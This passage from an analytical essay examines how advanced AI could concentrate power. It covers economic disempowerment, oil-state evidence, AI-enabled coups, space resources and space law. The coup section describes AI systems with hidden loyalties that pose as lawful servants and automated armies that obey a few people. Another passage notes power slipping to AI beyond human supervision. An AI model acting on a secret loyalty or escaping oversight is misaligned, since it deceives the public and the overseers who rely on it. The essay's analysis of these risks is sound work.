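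How far a country falls behind its rivals by paying its citizens depends on the type of payment. As a simple illustration, suppose two countries each have an income of 1,000 units, earn 100 per cent a year on their capital and reinvest whatever they do not pay out. One pays its citizens nothing. If the other pays its citizens a fixed 120 units a year, its economy ends up about 12 per cent smaller than its rival's, and the percentage gap then stops widening. If it instead pays them 12 per cent of its income every year, its economy is only 54 per cent as large as its rival's after ten years, and it keeps falling further behind. A country can therefore keep its people comfortable and still compete internationally, but it faces a growing disadvantage if it lets their incomes grow with the economy.

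The weakest part of the theory is that it treats the state as a single actor that invests in whatever is profitable. Politicians in a democracy also want to be re-elected, and voters could vote out a government that closed the schools, even if it barely needed their taxes. Drago and Laine include voting among the reasons powerful organisations care about people, and that reason would remain after the economic one was gone. They also believe that democracy is probably a precondition for avoiding the curse. To predict that democracies will suffer it too, they need a further argument that votes would stop mattering.

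### How the losses could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues add the economy and culture to that argument. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output pays for labour. People therefore influence production both as buyers and as workers who can withhold their labour. Without wages, they would lose their influence as workers and much of their influence as buyers.

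The losses could then spread from one institution to another. A company that replaces its staff with AI earns more and can spend some of the money lobbying for rules that favour further replacement. Citizens might want the government to protect their jobs, but they would compete with the company for politicians' attention and might get their news from AI systems they do not control. Officials would draft laws with AI advice, and the laws could become too complicated for most people to challenge. Elections might continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans this. Each organisation gives AI more work because it is cheaper or better, and organisations that hold back lose out to their competitors.

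In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps more so than ever, but have less and less say over where society is going. This has been compared with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The technofeudal scenario is usually closer to relative disempowerment.

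Their paper supports the claim that most people would lose influence more strongly than it supports the claim that a small class would gain it. They warn that power could pass to AI systems themselves, because AI work might become too fast and complicated for any human owner to supervise.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs defending, because mass unemployment could cause strikes, bans on automation or a collapse in the consumer spending that pays for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would keep AI advancing. That argument is convincing for companies in one market but less so for a whole country, where a law can bind every company at once, though foreign rivals would still have an advantage.

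### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Oil states are the best available test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil makes dictatorships less likely to become democracies, an effect they call the political resource curse.

Many early studies compared countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries may also differ in ways unrelated to oil, such as history or religion, so *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. It measured democracy with the Polity score, a standard rating. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, the relationship between resources and democracy was negative in eight, positive in 19 and unclear in the other 26. Further tests, covering up to 163 countries,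 also did not find that resources harmed democracy, and many of the results suggested that they helped it.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data but reached a different conclusion. They objected first that Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil countries with their own past. Many of these countries had become more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had become democratic much faster. Similarly, a medicine that slows recovery can seem harmless if it is tested only on people who take it, because they still get better.

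Their other objection was to the period the data covered. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so most of the two centuries of data were of little use for studying oil. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. According to one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, nationalisation raised governments' share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

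Andersen and Ross therefore allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. In simplified form, one of their models is

D = a·D₅ + b·O₅ + c·(O₅ × P) + other factors

D is a country's democracy score, and D₅ and O₅ are its score and its oil income per person five years earlier. P is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards, so b measures the effect of oil in the earlier period and b + c the effect in the later one. The other factors include income, civil war, fixed differences between countries and worldwide year-to-year changes. Andersen and Ross found that c was negative. Simple counts of transitions to democracy were consistent with this. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when only larger producers counted as oil countries.

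The size of the effect is less certain. An increase of $2,618 in annual oil income per person, one standard deviation in their data, was associated with a fall of one point in the democracy score over five years. If the change came in 1984 instead of 1980, the fall was 4.7 points. Even on their more generous calculation, oil explained only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy within the authoritarian oil states. They think these models probably understate the harm, because the models combine autocracies and democracies, while other research finds that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies.

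Later work favours Andersen and Ross. Lall (2017) reanalysed the data using multiple imputation, which fills gaps with several plausible estimates instead of leaving out incomplete cases. He also found the negative relationship, but only after the nationalisations. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because good data on its timing are lacking. The pattern still fits the leverage argument well, because the damage appears when governments get the money.

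However, the evidence concerns governments that become independent of their citizens. It has little bearing on private owners who take over a government, and there is no clear sign of a resource curse in the period when private companies kept the oil profits. The evidence also suggests that public ownership of AI could be dangerous, at least under a dictator, who would gain the kind of income that helped rulers of oil-rich states stay in power.

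### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and the country has remained one of the world's most democratic. But Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway's success. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

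Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a large windfall, which is good news for countries that are already democracies when AGI arrives. But it shows this only for a country that still needs its people. If oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue, most of the revenue still comes from elsewhere. Much of the economy also runs on human work, and the government needs nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors as much as any other does. A better comparison would be a Norway in which oil made up 95 per cent of the economy and machines did nearly all the work, but no such country has existed.

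For dictatorships, Drago and Laine borrow a comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

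Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to fear. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt buy support with welfare, while those who feel safe keep the money. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a ruler who gives in under pressure can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones might remove the pressure. Oman's people also gained excellent public services without gaining the right to replace the sultan. An owner of AGI might be just as generous, since it would cost very little, but the beneficiaries would have no way to make the owner provide for them.

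### Taking power with AI

Most people could also lose political influence suddenly, through a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattack.

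A coup has always needed many participants, any of whom can refuse to take part or expose the plan. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. First, an institution might replace its staff with AI that is personally loyal to its leader, leaving nobody who would refuse an unlawful order. Second, the AI might have a secret loyalty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their comparison of such a system to a spy who appears to serve the law and the public while working for someone else. Many AI workers can be built from a few systems, so one hidden loyalty could spread through a whole workforce. Third, a few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

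All of this could happen even if AI obeys its controller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could help one country, company or person gain almost all global power.

The argument is persuasive about what could happen, but how likely it is is hard to judge from history because no one has ever commanded a fully automated army. The danger also depends on choices governments have not yet made, such as whether to let one supplier or one official control all their military AI. Davidson and colleagues propose audits and other safeguards for this reason.

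### How money, force and persuasion combine

The sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four kinds: economic, military, ideological and political. They overlap, but today they are surprisingly separate. A senior police official can have great authority and a modest salary, and a famous singer can influence millions of fans without commanding any soldiers. A billionaire can fund a party or buy a newspaper but cannot easily buy an army, because soldiers have their own loyalties and laws.

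AI could make it much easier to turn one kind of power into another. If robots can fight, investigate and administer, a rich person or company can buy these abilities by paying for computing power and factories, without having to persuade soldiers, investigators and officials to cooperate. Private owners could gain military power if governments let them arm their machines or came to depend on them for weapons. They could then use that power to protect their property from a hostile legislature.

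Ideological power may shift earlier because it doesn't depend on robots. A UK government study found that AI models were already more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. Persuading someone in a chat falls far short of changing their political loyalty, and rival parties could use the same tools. But a company that controlled the assistant most people consulted about politics would have an advantage that rivals could not easily overcome with better messaging.

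Political power is the most important of the four kinds for ordinary people, because governments can tax fortunes, restrict weapons and break up companies. It is also the easiest for people who hold the other three to gain, by buying influence or intimidating officials. A gradual loss of popular influence could make a coup easier, because a government that had already replaced its soldiers and officials with AI to save money would have removed the people most likely to resist one.

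### Rival owners, governments and voters

If several companies and countries had comparable AI, none could easily overpower the rest. Drago and Laine expect this balance because they think a shortage of robots will slow the leaders. Rival owners would have good reason to expose each other's plots, and those who wanted to control an elected government would still need votes. But rivalry protects people better against a coup than against a gradual loss of influence. The competition that keeps any one owner from taking over also pushes all of them to replace people, and two equally strong owners could block each other for centuries without needing anyone else.

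Governments might also keep command of AI. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all AGI and robots, trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be useless because nobody would want the strikers' labour, and robot soldiers would never change sides. A commenter replied that governments do not depend on the kindness of companies, since they collect taxes by force. Defence contractors could in theory raise a private army against the American government today, but in practice that is nowhere near feasible. The commenter added that most of what capitalists own is legal title, which has value only if the authorities enforce it. Obedient AI would strengthen whoever held formal authority, and a government with an army has more of that than a company does.

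Another commenter objected that human conspirators have to recruit other humans, who may inform the police, whereas an AI army would keep the secret. This is a strong reply to the comparison with defence contractors. But officials who control the military's AI could plot in the same way, so the objection does not show that owners would beat the government. Such a plot by officials might lead to a dictatorship that took the billionaires' property too.

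The first commenter also doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive 60 per cent of national income. The treatment of retired people supports this doubt. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians compete for their votes and hesitate to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the soldiers and officials who enforce their rights are human. Nobody knows whether a democracy would treat its citizens as well if none of them worked or served in the army.

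People would lose their leverage at different times. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers first, beginning with the most junior, and robots to take longer. Soldiers, builders and nurses might still be hard to replace after many accountants had lost their jobs. During those years, citizens would have the vote and some of their old leverage, which they could use to tax AI income or decide who may command armed robots. But losing relative power might feel like prosperity, with cheaper goods, better services and no obvious moment to object. If voters waited until the army and civil service were fully automated, a new law's effect would depend on whether the machines obeyed the legislature or the person giving them orders.

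## The resources of space and the advantage of moving first

Nearly all the energy and matter within humanity's reach is in places where people cannot live, but machines that obey their owners could work there. The first company or government to build an industry in space might end up with more energy than all the countries on Earth combined, without taking anything that anyone already owned.

### How much energy there is

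The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of this. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, around a ten-thousandth of what Earth receives. If energy use kept doubling, it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth after about 13 doublings and the Sun's whole output after about 44.

National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. At that pace, 44 doublings would take about 1,300 years. At one doubling a year, they would take 44 years, and at one a month, less than four years.

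Industry would have a reason to leave Earth before it used all the planet's sunlight. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse point out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 12 years. Asteroids, moons and other planets also hold far more of the materials that are relatively scarce on Earth.

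### Industry that copies itself

Growth at this pace would require machines that make more machines. In a self-replicating industry, robots mine ore, refine it and turn it into more robots, factories and power plants. Because robots do the work, a shortage of workers doesn't limit growth, and each new factory adds to the capacity for building the next one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how fast people now build factories and robots. They suggest that at its fastest, output might double in days or weeks, because some organisms copy themselves that quickly or faster. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also treats life as proof that self-replicating machines are possible. Life does prove that matter can copy itself, but bacteria don't have to make computer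 chips, which currently takes specialised suppliers in many countries.

In space, an owner would need to launch only the first machines, which would build the rest from local material. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how such machines could capture most of the Sun's output by using material from Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors would power mines on Mercury, and the mines would supply material for more collectors, which would power more mining. In the paper's calculation, the machines take 31 years to dismantle the planet and remove 99 per cent of the material in the last four.

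The schedule leaves out refining the ore and building the first factories, but it allows five years to build each collector, which seems slow for a fully automated industry. Heat may be a bigger obstacle, as the title of one critical essay, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, suggests. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity takes at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much in about 80 minutes, so the supply of energy is not the problem. But if machines did the lifting in four years and a tenth of the energy stayed behind as heat, the surface would reach about 4,000 degrees Celsius, hot enough to boil iron.

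However, a swarm would not need the whole planet. One per cent of Mercury, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer about as heavy per square metre as office paper. Lifting that much material over 31 years, with the same proportion of waste heat, would heat the surface to about 650 degrees, compared with about 430 on its day side now. If self-replicating industry works, building a swarm within a human lifetime looks physically possible, though finishing one in a few years would be much harder.

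### Light speed and the expanding universe

Outside the solar system, the main limit is distance. A probe would carry enough information and equipment to start an industry at its destination, and that industry would then build more probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at 99 per cent of the speed of light, probes could reach the ten closest star systems in about a decade. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* estimates that covering the Milky Way would take 4 million to 300 million years. That is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years.

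Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing launched today could ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. That leaves about 10 billion reachable galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars, and most of them are up to 30 billion years' travel away. On standard cosmological figures, each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable volume, or roughly two galaxies, out of range. Unless another civilisation or group set out first, one that left a century late would therefore lose almost nothing.

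Energy would not be a serious constraint for the owner of a Dyson swarm. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of light speed is less than the Sun emits in a minute. That figure covers only acceleration, and the probes would also have to survive collisions with particles on the way and slow down on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg analyse both problems.

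If expansion is this easy, it is odd that nobody else seems to have done it. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation could already have reached us from any of millions of galaxies. One explanation is that civilisations are extremely rare. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) mentions others, including errors that build up as probes copy themselves and a decision by intelligent beings to ban such probes as too risky. Nobody knows which explanation is right, and some would make interstellar settlement harder than it appears from the energy figures.

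### How a temporary lead could become permanent

MacAskill gives a short version of the first-mover argument in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). A country or company with a temporary lead in AI could use it to reach the resources of the solar system before anyone else. Since nobody owns them, it would not need to buy them or conquer anybody. With up to a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth, it would then outgrow its rivals and keep its material lead even after they caught up in technology.

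MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the growth of Russia, which was a modest regional state in the mid-1500s and had expanded its territory fiftyfold by 1900, partly thanks to better military technology. Russia lost its technological lead long ago but is still powerful largely because of its land. The comparison illustrates well how long territory can outlast the advantage that won it. But Russia had to fight people who already lived on much of that land, whereas nobody lives on the asteroids. Taking them would cause less immediate harm, so other countries might be slower to resist.

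Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* contains an example of how quickly a growth gap can matter. If the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, then after ten years, assuming they started equal, the American economy is

(2.5 / 2)^10 ≈ 9.3

times as large. Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush its rival. Yet China would have grown about a thousandfold in the meantime, and just over three more years at the same rate would bring it to where the United States was in year ten. If American growth stopped because it had reached the limits of technology, the gap would soon close. It would stay open if the United States had already claimed the sunlight and asteroids that China needed for those three years.

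### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, one of the authors of the study of AI-enabled coups, asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a country could become dominant by economic growth alone. At present, countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative sizes. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because an economy could turn its output into more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. His simplified formula is

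Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this formula the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

For example, suppose two countries that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 a year. They initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent. After 15 years they have reached 600 and 100. A year and a half later they are at 6,000 and about 118, and the larger country produces 98 per cent of the total. Soon afterwards the formula gives it infinite output, which is impossible, but the gap opens well before that. The larger country needs fewer than seven doublings to reach 98 per cent, and Earth's sunlight could support about 13, so in principle a country could outgrow the rest of the world before space industry mattered much.

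Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Even on his assumptions, a country needs more than half of world output to begin with, because the others can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Multiplying a quarter by eight gives more than 100 per cent, so his estimate works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

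The contest could have three stages: for Earth, for the solar system and for the galaxy. A country that already dominated Earth could probably take the solar system on its own terms. If nobody dominated Earth, a weaker country or a company might still win the solar system by starting early in space. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy would then be best placed to launch probes to other stars, and perhaps to stop rivals from launching theirs. Most of the danger of a single winner therefore lies in the first two stages.

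### Trade, leaks and force

A leading country would find it hard to keep its technology to itself. Countries such as Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting inventions that others had already paid to develop. Rivals can take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy, and train their own AI on the answers of a system whose developer sells access to the public.

Leaders would also want to trade. Davidson gives the example of an American AI that teaches German workers to make advanced robots in existing German factories. American companies would compete to sell this advice, which could leave the robots and much of the profit in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines would probably be too.

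A government could forbid such sales, but its own economy would suffer. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. If output later doubled every year, a country could make up that loss in under two years. He thinks a country with more than half of world output could win this way, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, which would make its own people poorer for a time. Democracies might well refuse to do this, but a small group that had taken over the government with the help of obedient AI might go ahead. The country's lead would then become rule by a few owners.

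Leaks might also become rarer. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and no human spy can join the staff. Even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start. Such secrecy is plausible for research but less so for products, since a country that sells robots abroad cannot stop buyers from taking them apart.

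The commenter adds the condition that the rest of the world does not attack or impose a very strict embargo. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, which is an important omission because a nuclear power that expected to become permanently powerless would have reason to threaten war while the threat still worked. It might also accept a deal, since it could become a thousand times richer even while losing its relative position. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if seizing space resources clearly broke international law.

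The leader's own allies might hesitate too. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a bloc united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a competitor catches up. Its equipment would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling to take about a year. He later added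 that it looked more plausible if AI had first greatly improved itself through better software. The government would also have to let the company do it, even though so much industry could easily produce weapons.

### Catching up around the Sun

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of the world's output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Simple arithmetic suggests it could, without stopping anyone else from expanding. Suppose two rivals invest the same amount in self-replicating collectors, output doubles every year, and one starts five years earlier. The leader stays 2^5, or 32, times as large, so it holds 97 per cent when the two are using all of the Sun's energy. If doubling takes five years instead, the same head start gives the leader only two-thirds. A country that began with 60 per cent of world output, and invested in proportion to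 its size, would need a head start of about 2.6 doublings to end up with 90 per cent.

A latecomer can make up for lost time by investing more. If the leader started with $1 billion of equipment in space, a rival five years behind would need $32 billion, which many governments could afford. A rival ten years behind would need about $1 trillion of equipment and enough rockets to launch it. Rivals would therefore have several years to respond, but they might not notice the swarm, because its early stages could look like ordinary asteroid mining.

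Slow returns could also deter the leader from investing in space. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, most of the material arrives in the last few years, so investors would see little for more than two decades. A country in a close race on Earth may prefer to have its robots build factories at home, which would bring returns sooner. Early space industry would suit a leader whose position was already secure, or a patient owner whom nobody could vote out.

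Even a large lead would not automatically be safe. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those behind them, so a latecomer with more heat-resistant equipment could build between the leader's swarm and the Sun and take its sunlight. The leader might respond by destroying the new collectors. Keeping a share of the sunlight would therefore depend on an agreement or the ability to use force.

Early arrival already brings advantages near Earth. Gartner and Friedl (2023), in *Per Antitrust Ad Astra Monopolies and International Space Law*, argue that high costs, economies of scale and limited room let early space companies secure their lead, and that latecomers may also have to accept harsh terms for the technology they need. Phenomenal World (2026) likewise describes orbital positions and radio frequencies as scarce, so early occupation is difficult to reverse. However, the useful orbits around Earth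 are much more crowded than the asteroids, so these cases are better evidence about the first steps into space than about the division of the solar system.

### Could a leader shut the others out?

A leader might also try to keep everyone else on Earth by filling the surrounding orbits with debris. Moorhouse examines this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. Collisions in orbit create fragments that cause further collisions, and a runaway chain of collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, could make satellites very expensive to operate. Moorhouse thinks an accidental chain would barely raise the cost of leaving Earth, because a rocket crosses the dangerous region in minutes while a satellite stays in it for years.

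He is more worried about someone deliberately releasing huge quantities of fine debris after establishing a self-sufficient base elsewhere. But this plan also has serious problems. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, so other countries could attack them before there was enough debris to block access to space. They could also launch their own craft in that time, and those craft would only have to delay the leader. Thin layers of shielding can break small fragments into harmless clouds, and air resistance gradually clears debris from low orbits, so the leader would have to keep adding more.

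A base on the Moon would be safer from attack but would not make this much easier, because anything launched from there must brake to stay in low Earth orbit. Moorhouse also makes an argument I find hard to rebut, that a leader strong enough to survive the retaliation could probably have taken over Earth without the debris.

According to a reply to the LessWrong post *Could space debris block access to outer space*, debris is unlikely to trap civilisation on Earth for long. It is somewhat more likely that a first mover would use debris to make it more expensive for others to catch up.

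### Other stars and other galaxies

Over interstellar distances, speed can matter more than an early start. If one probe leaves at half the speed of light and a rival follows ten years later at 99 per cent, the rival overtakes it about ten light years from Earth. Even if the first probe travels at 98 per cent of light speed, the second passes it within about 1,000 light years, a small fraction of the Milky Way's width of about 100,000 light years. The leader could also send faster probes later. Once everyone's probes were about as fast as physics allows, whoever launched first at that speed would arrive first everywhere.

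Arriving first would matter if settled star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think. An attacker would see its target as it was years earlier and would have to send weapons across light-years, while the defenders would have a whole star's energy nearby. But the same advantage would protect a latecomer that reached even a few stars before the leader did.

Latecomers would not need to be rich, either. If less than a minute of the Sun's full output can accelerate a probe for every reachable galaxy, someone with a thousandth of that output could do it in less than a day. To exclude them, a leader would have to stop their launches by force or get everyone to recognise its claims, because owning more would not be enough.

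For people on Earth, the solar system matters far more than other galaxies. The owner of a Dyson swarm could run more AI and build more weapons than all other countries combined. Signals between the swarm and Earth would take only minutes, so the owner could use that AI and those weapons to decide who governs Earth. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so an owner on Earth would wait about five million years for a reply to an order sent there. MacAskill points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how they are divided matters enormously for the very long run. But owning them would not give anyone an army or an income on Earth in the meantime.

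## Who may own and who can reach space resources today

No country may own the Moon, an asteroid or any other body in space, but several countries let their companies own whatever they dig out of one. This distinction has mattered little in practice because nobody has yet mined anything in space for profit. It would matter a great deal to the first company with machines that could take an asteroid apart, because those countries' laws could let it own all the material.

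### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I requires countries to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, however rich or poor. Article II bars any country from acquiring territory in space by declaring sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Article VI makes each government responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

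Because Article II mentions only national appropriation, some lawyers conclude that a private company could own land on the Moon. An opinion piece, City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, explains that they rely on the interpretive rule that a text expressly naming one thing excludes the others. It describes a large business opportunity but says the law is uncertain. The argument for private ownership looks weak, because an owner needs a government to recognise the title and remove trespassers. A government that did so for land on the Moon would be exercising authority over it, which comes close to appropriation "by any other means".

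The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further, declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committing its parties to set up an international regime for mining once it became feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. According to The Space Review's *Space mining*, many states stayed out largely because they did not want to share the benefits.

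Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it wherever it goes. Governments might therefore be able to tax industry in space, since machines there would not automatically be outside every country's jurisdiction, the outcome Trammell and Patel fear. But an owner could try to register the machines with whichever government asked for the least, as many shipowners do now.

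### Ice, craters and asteroids

In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell resources they extract in space. The law disclaims any American sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters often compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch.

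Signatories of the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, take the same view. They affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords had more than 60 members by February 2026, according to *UAE Leads International Expert Team on Space Situational Awareness* (Emirati news agency WAM, 2026). China and Russia have not signed. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, considers the Accords' position on extraction hard to reconcile with the treaty, because extraction implies ownership and Article II rules out appropriation by use.

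*Space mining* predicts that the first miners will look for water in craters near the Moon's south pole, in places the Sun never reaches, rather than for precious metals on asteroids. In one design, mirrors on a crater's rim direct sunlight onto the ice beneath a dome. Under American law, a company using this design would own the water it extracted but not the crater. But the American government also holds that miners keep ownership of their equipment and whatever rights against interference come with it. If the company's mirrors took up the only sunny stretch of the rim and its domes covered most of the ice, a rival could lawfully enter the crater but would have nothing left to use.

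The Accords also provide for safety zones, where an operator asks others to coordinate with it before approaching. A zone is supposed to be temporary and no larger than the work requires, and signatories promise to respect other countries' free access. An operator could still keep others out by drawing a zone too large and repeatedly renewing it. The Stimson Center points out that there is no clear legal basis for resolving a dispute if the United States and China want overlapping areas for their Moon bases. Members of the Accords have started to consider such conflicts, and at a 2025 workshop in Abu Dhabi they practised responding to missions that came too close together or competed for the same resources.

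Machines that copy themselves would make the gap in the law much larger. On the American reading, a company cannot own an asteroid but can own all the material its robots dig out of it. The same reasoning would apply to Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg would use as raw material for a Dyson swarm. The swarm's owner would own the collectors, and there is no law on who owns the sunlight that falls on them. A leader could therefore acquire most of the solar system's useful resources without claiming territory. A court might well rule that consuming a whole planet is appropriation by use, but someone would have to bring the case and enforce the judgment.

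### The talks at the United Nations

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) set up a working group on space resources in 2021. The group's first formal draft, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), appeared in March 2025. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that states at that year's session broadly agreed that the Outer Space Treaty applies and that nobody may appropriate territory. This was modest progress, since states had already agreed to this in the 1967 treaty.

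The disagreement is over extraction. One proposed principle repeats the Artemis statement that extraction is not inherently national appropriation, with optional wording in square brackets. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists this principle among four proposals on which states had reached no common understanding. Under a draft preamble from COPUOS, also in brackets, the principles would create no legally binding rights or obligations.

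Under the timetable in the group's report (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, 2026), the chair and vice-chair were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September 2026. The group planned up to six more meetings, the first on 24 September, to reach consensus by 2027. Even if it keeps to this timetable, it will probably produce a set of recommendations.

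The United States sees no need for a comprehensive international regime. Norway and Austria want the group to learn from the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Belgium asks for guarantees that all countries will get a fair share of the profits, and Ethiopia stresses equality among states, which is the main concern of many developing countries.

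China's position is less clear. Like the United States, it has stayed out of the Moon Agreement, so it has no treaty duty to share what it mines. It prefers to write rules in UN bodies. In 2026 it joined Russia and Brazil in proposing a resolution on radio frequencies for lunar missions, which the International Telecommunication Union adopted. In Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026), a Chinese expert called these frequencies a resource of all humankind and opposed unilateral appropriation. But he was speaking to a state newspaper, and only about radio. China could still prefer looser rules for ice if it expects to mine the Moon.

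The seabed is also a discouraging model. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reports that the Seabed Authority's council ended its March 2026 meeting without finishing a mining code or agreeing on how to share the benefits. Meanwhile, The Metals Company was trying to mine international waters under an American licence instead of through the Authority. If a body with its own treaty and staff cannot stop a company from bypassing it, non-binding principles for space would probably do no better.

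### Who can reach space

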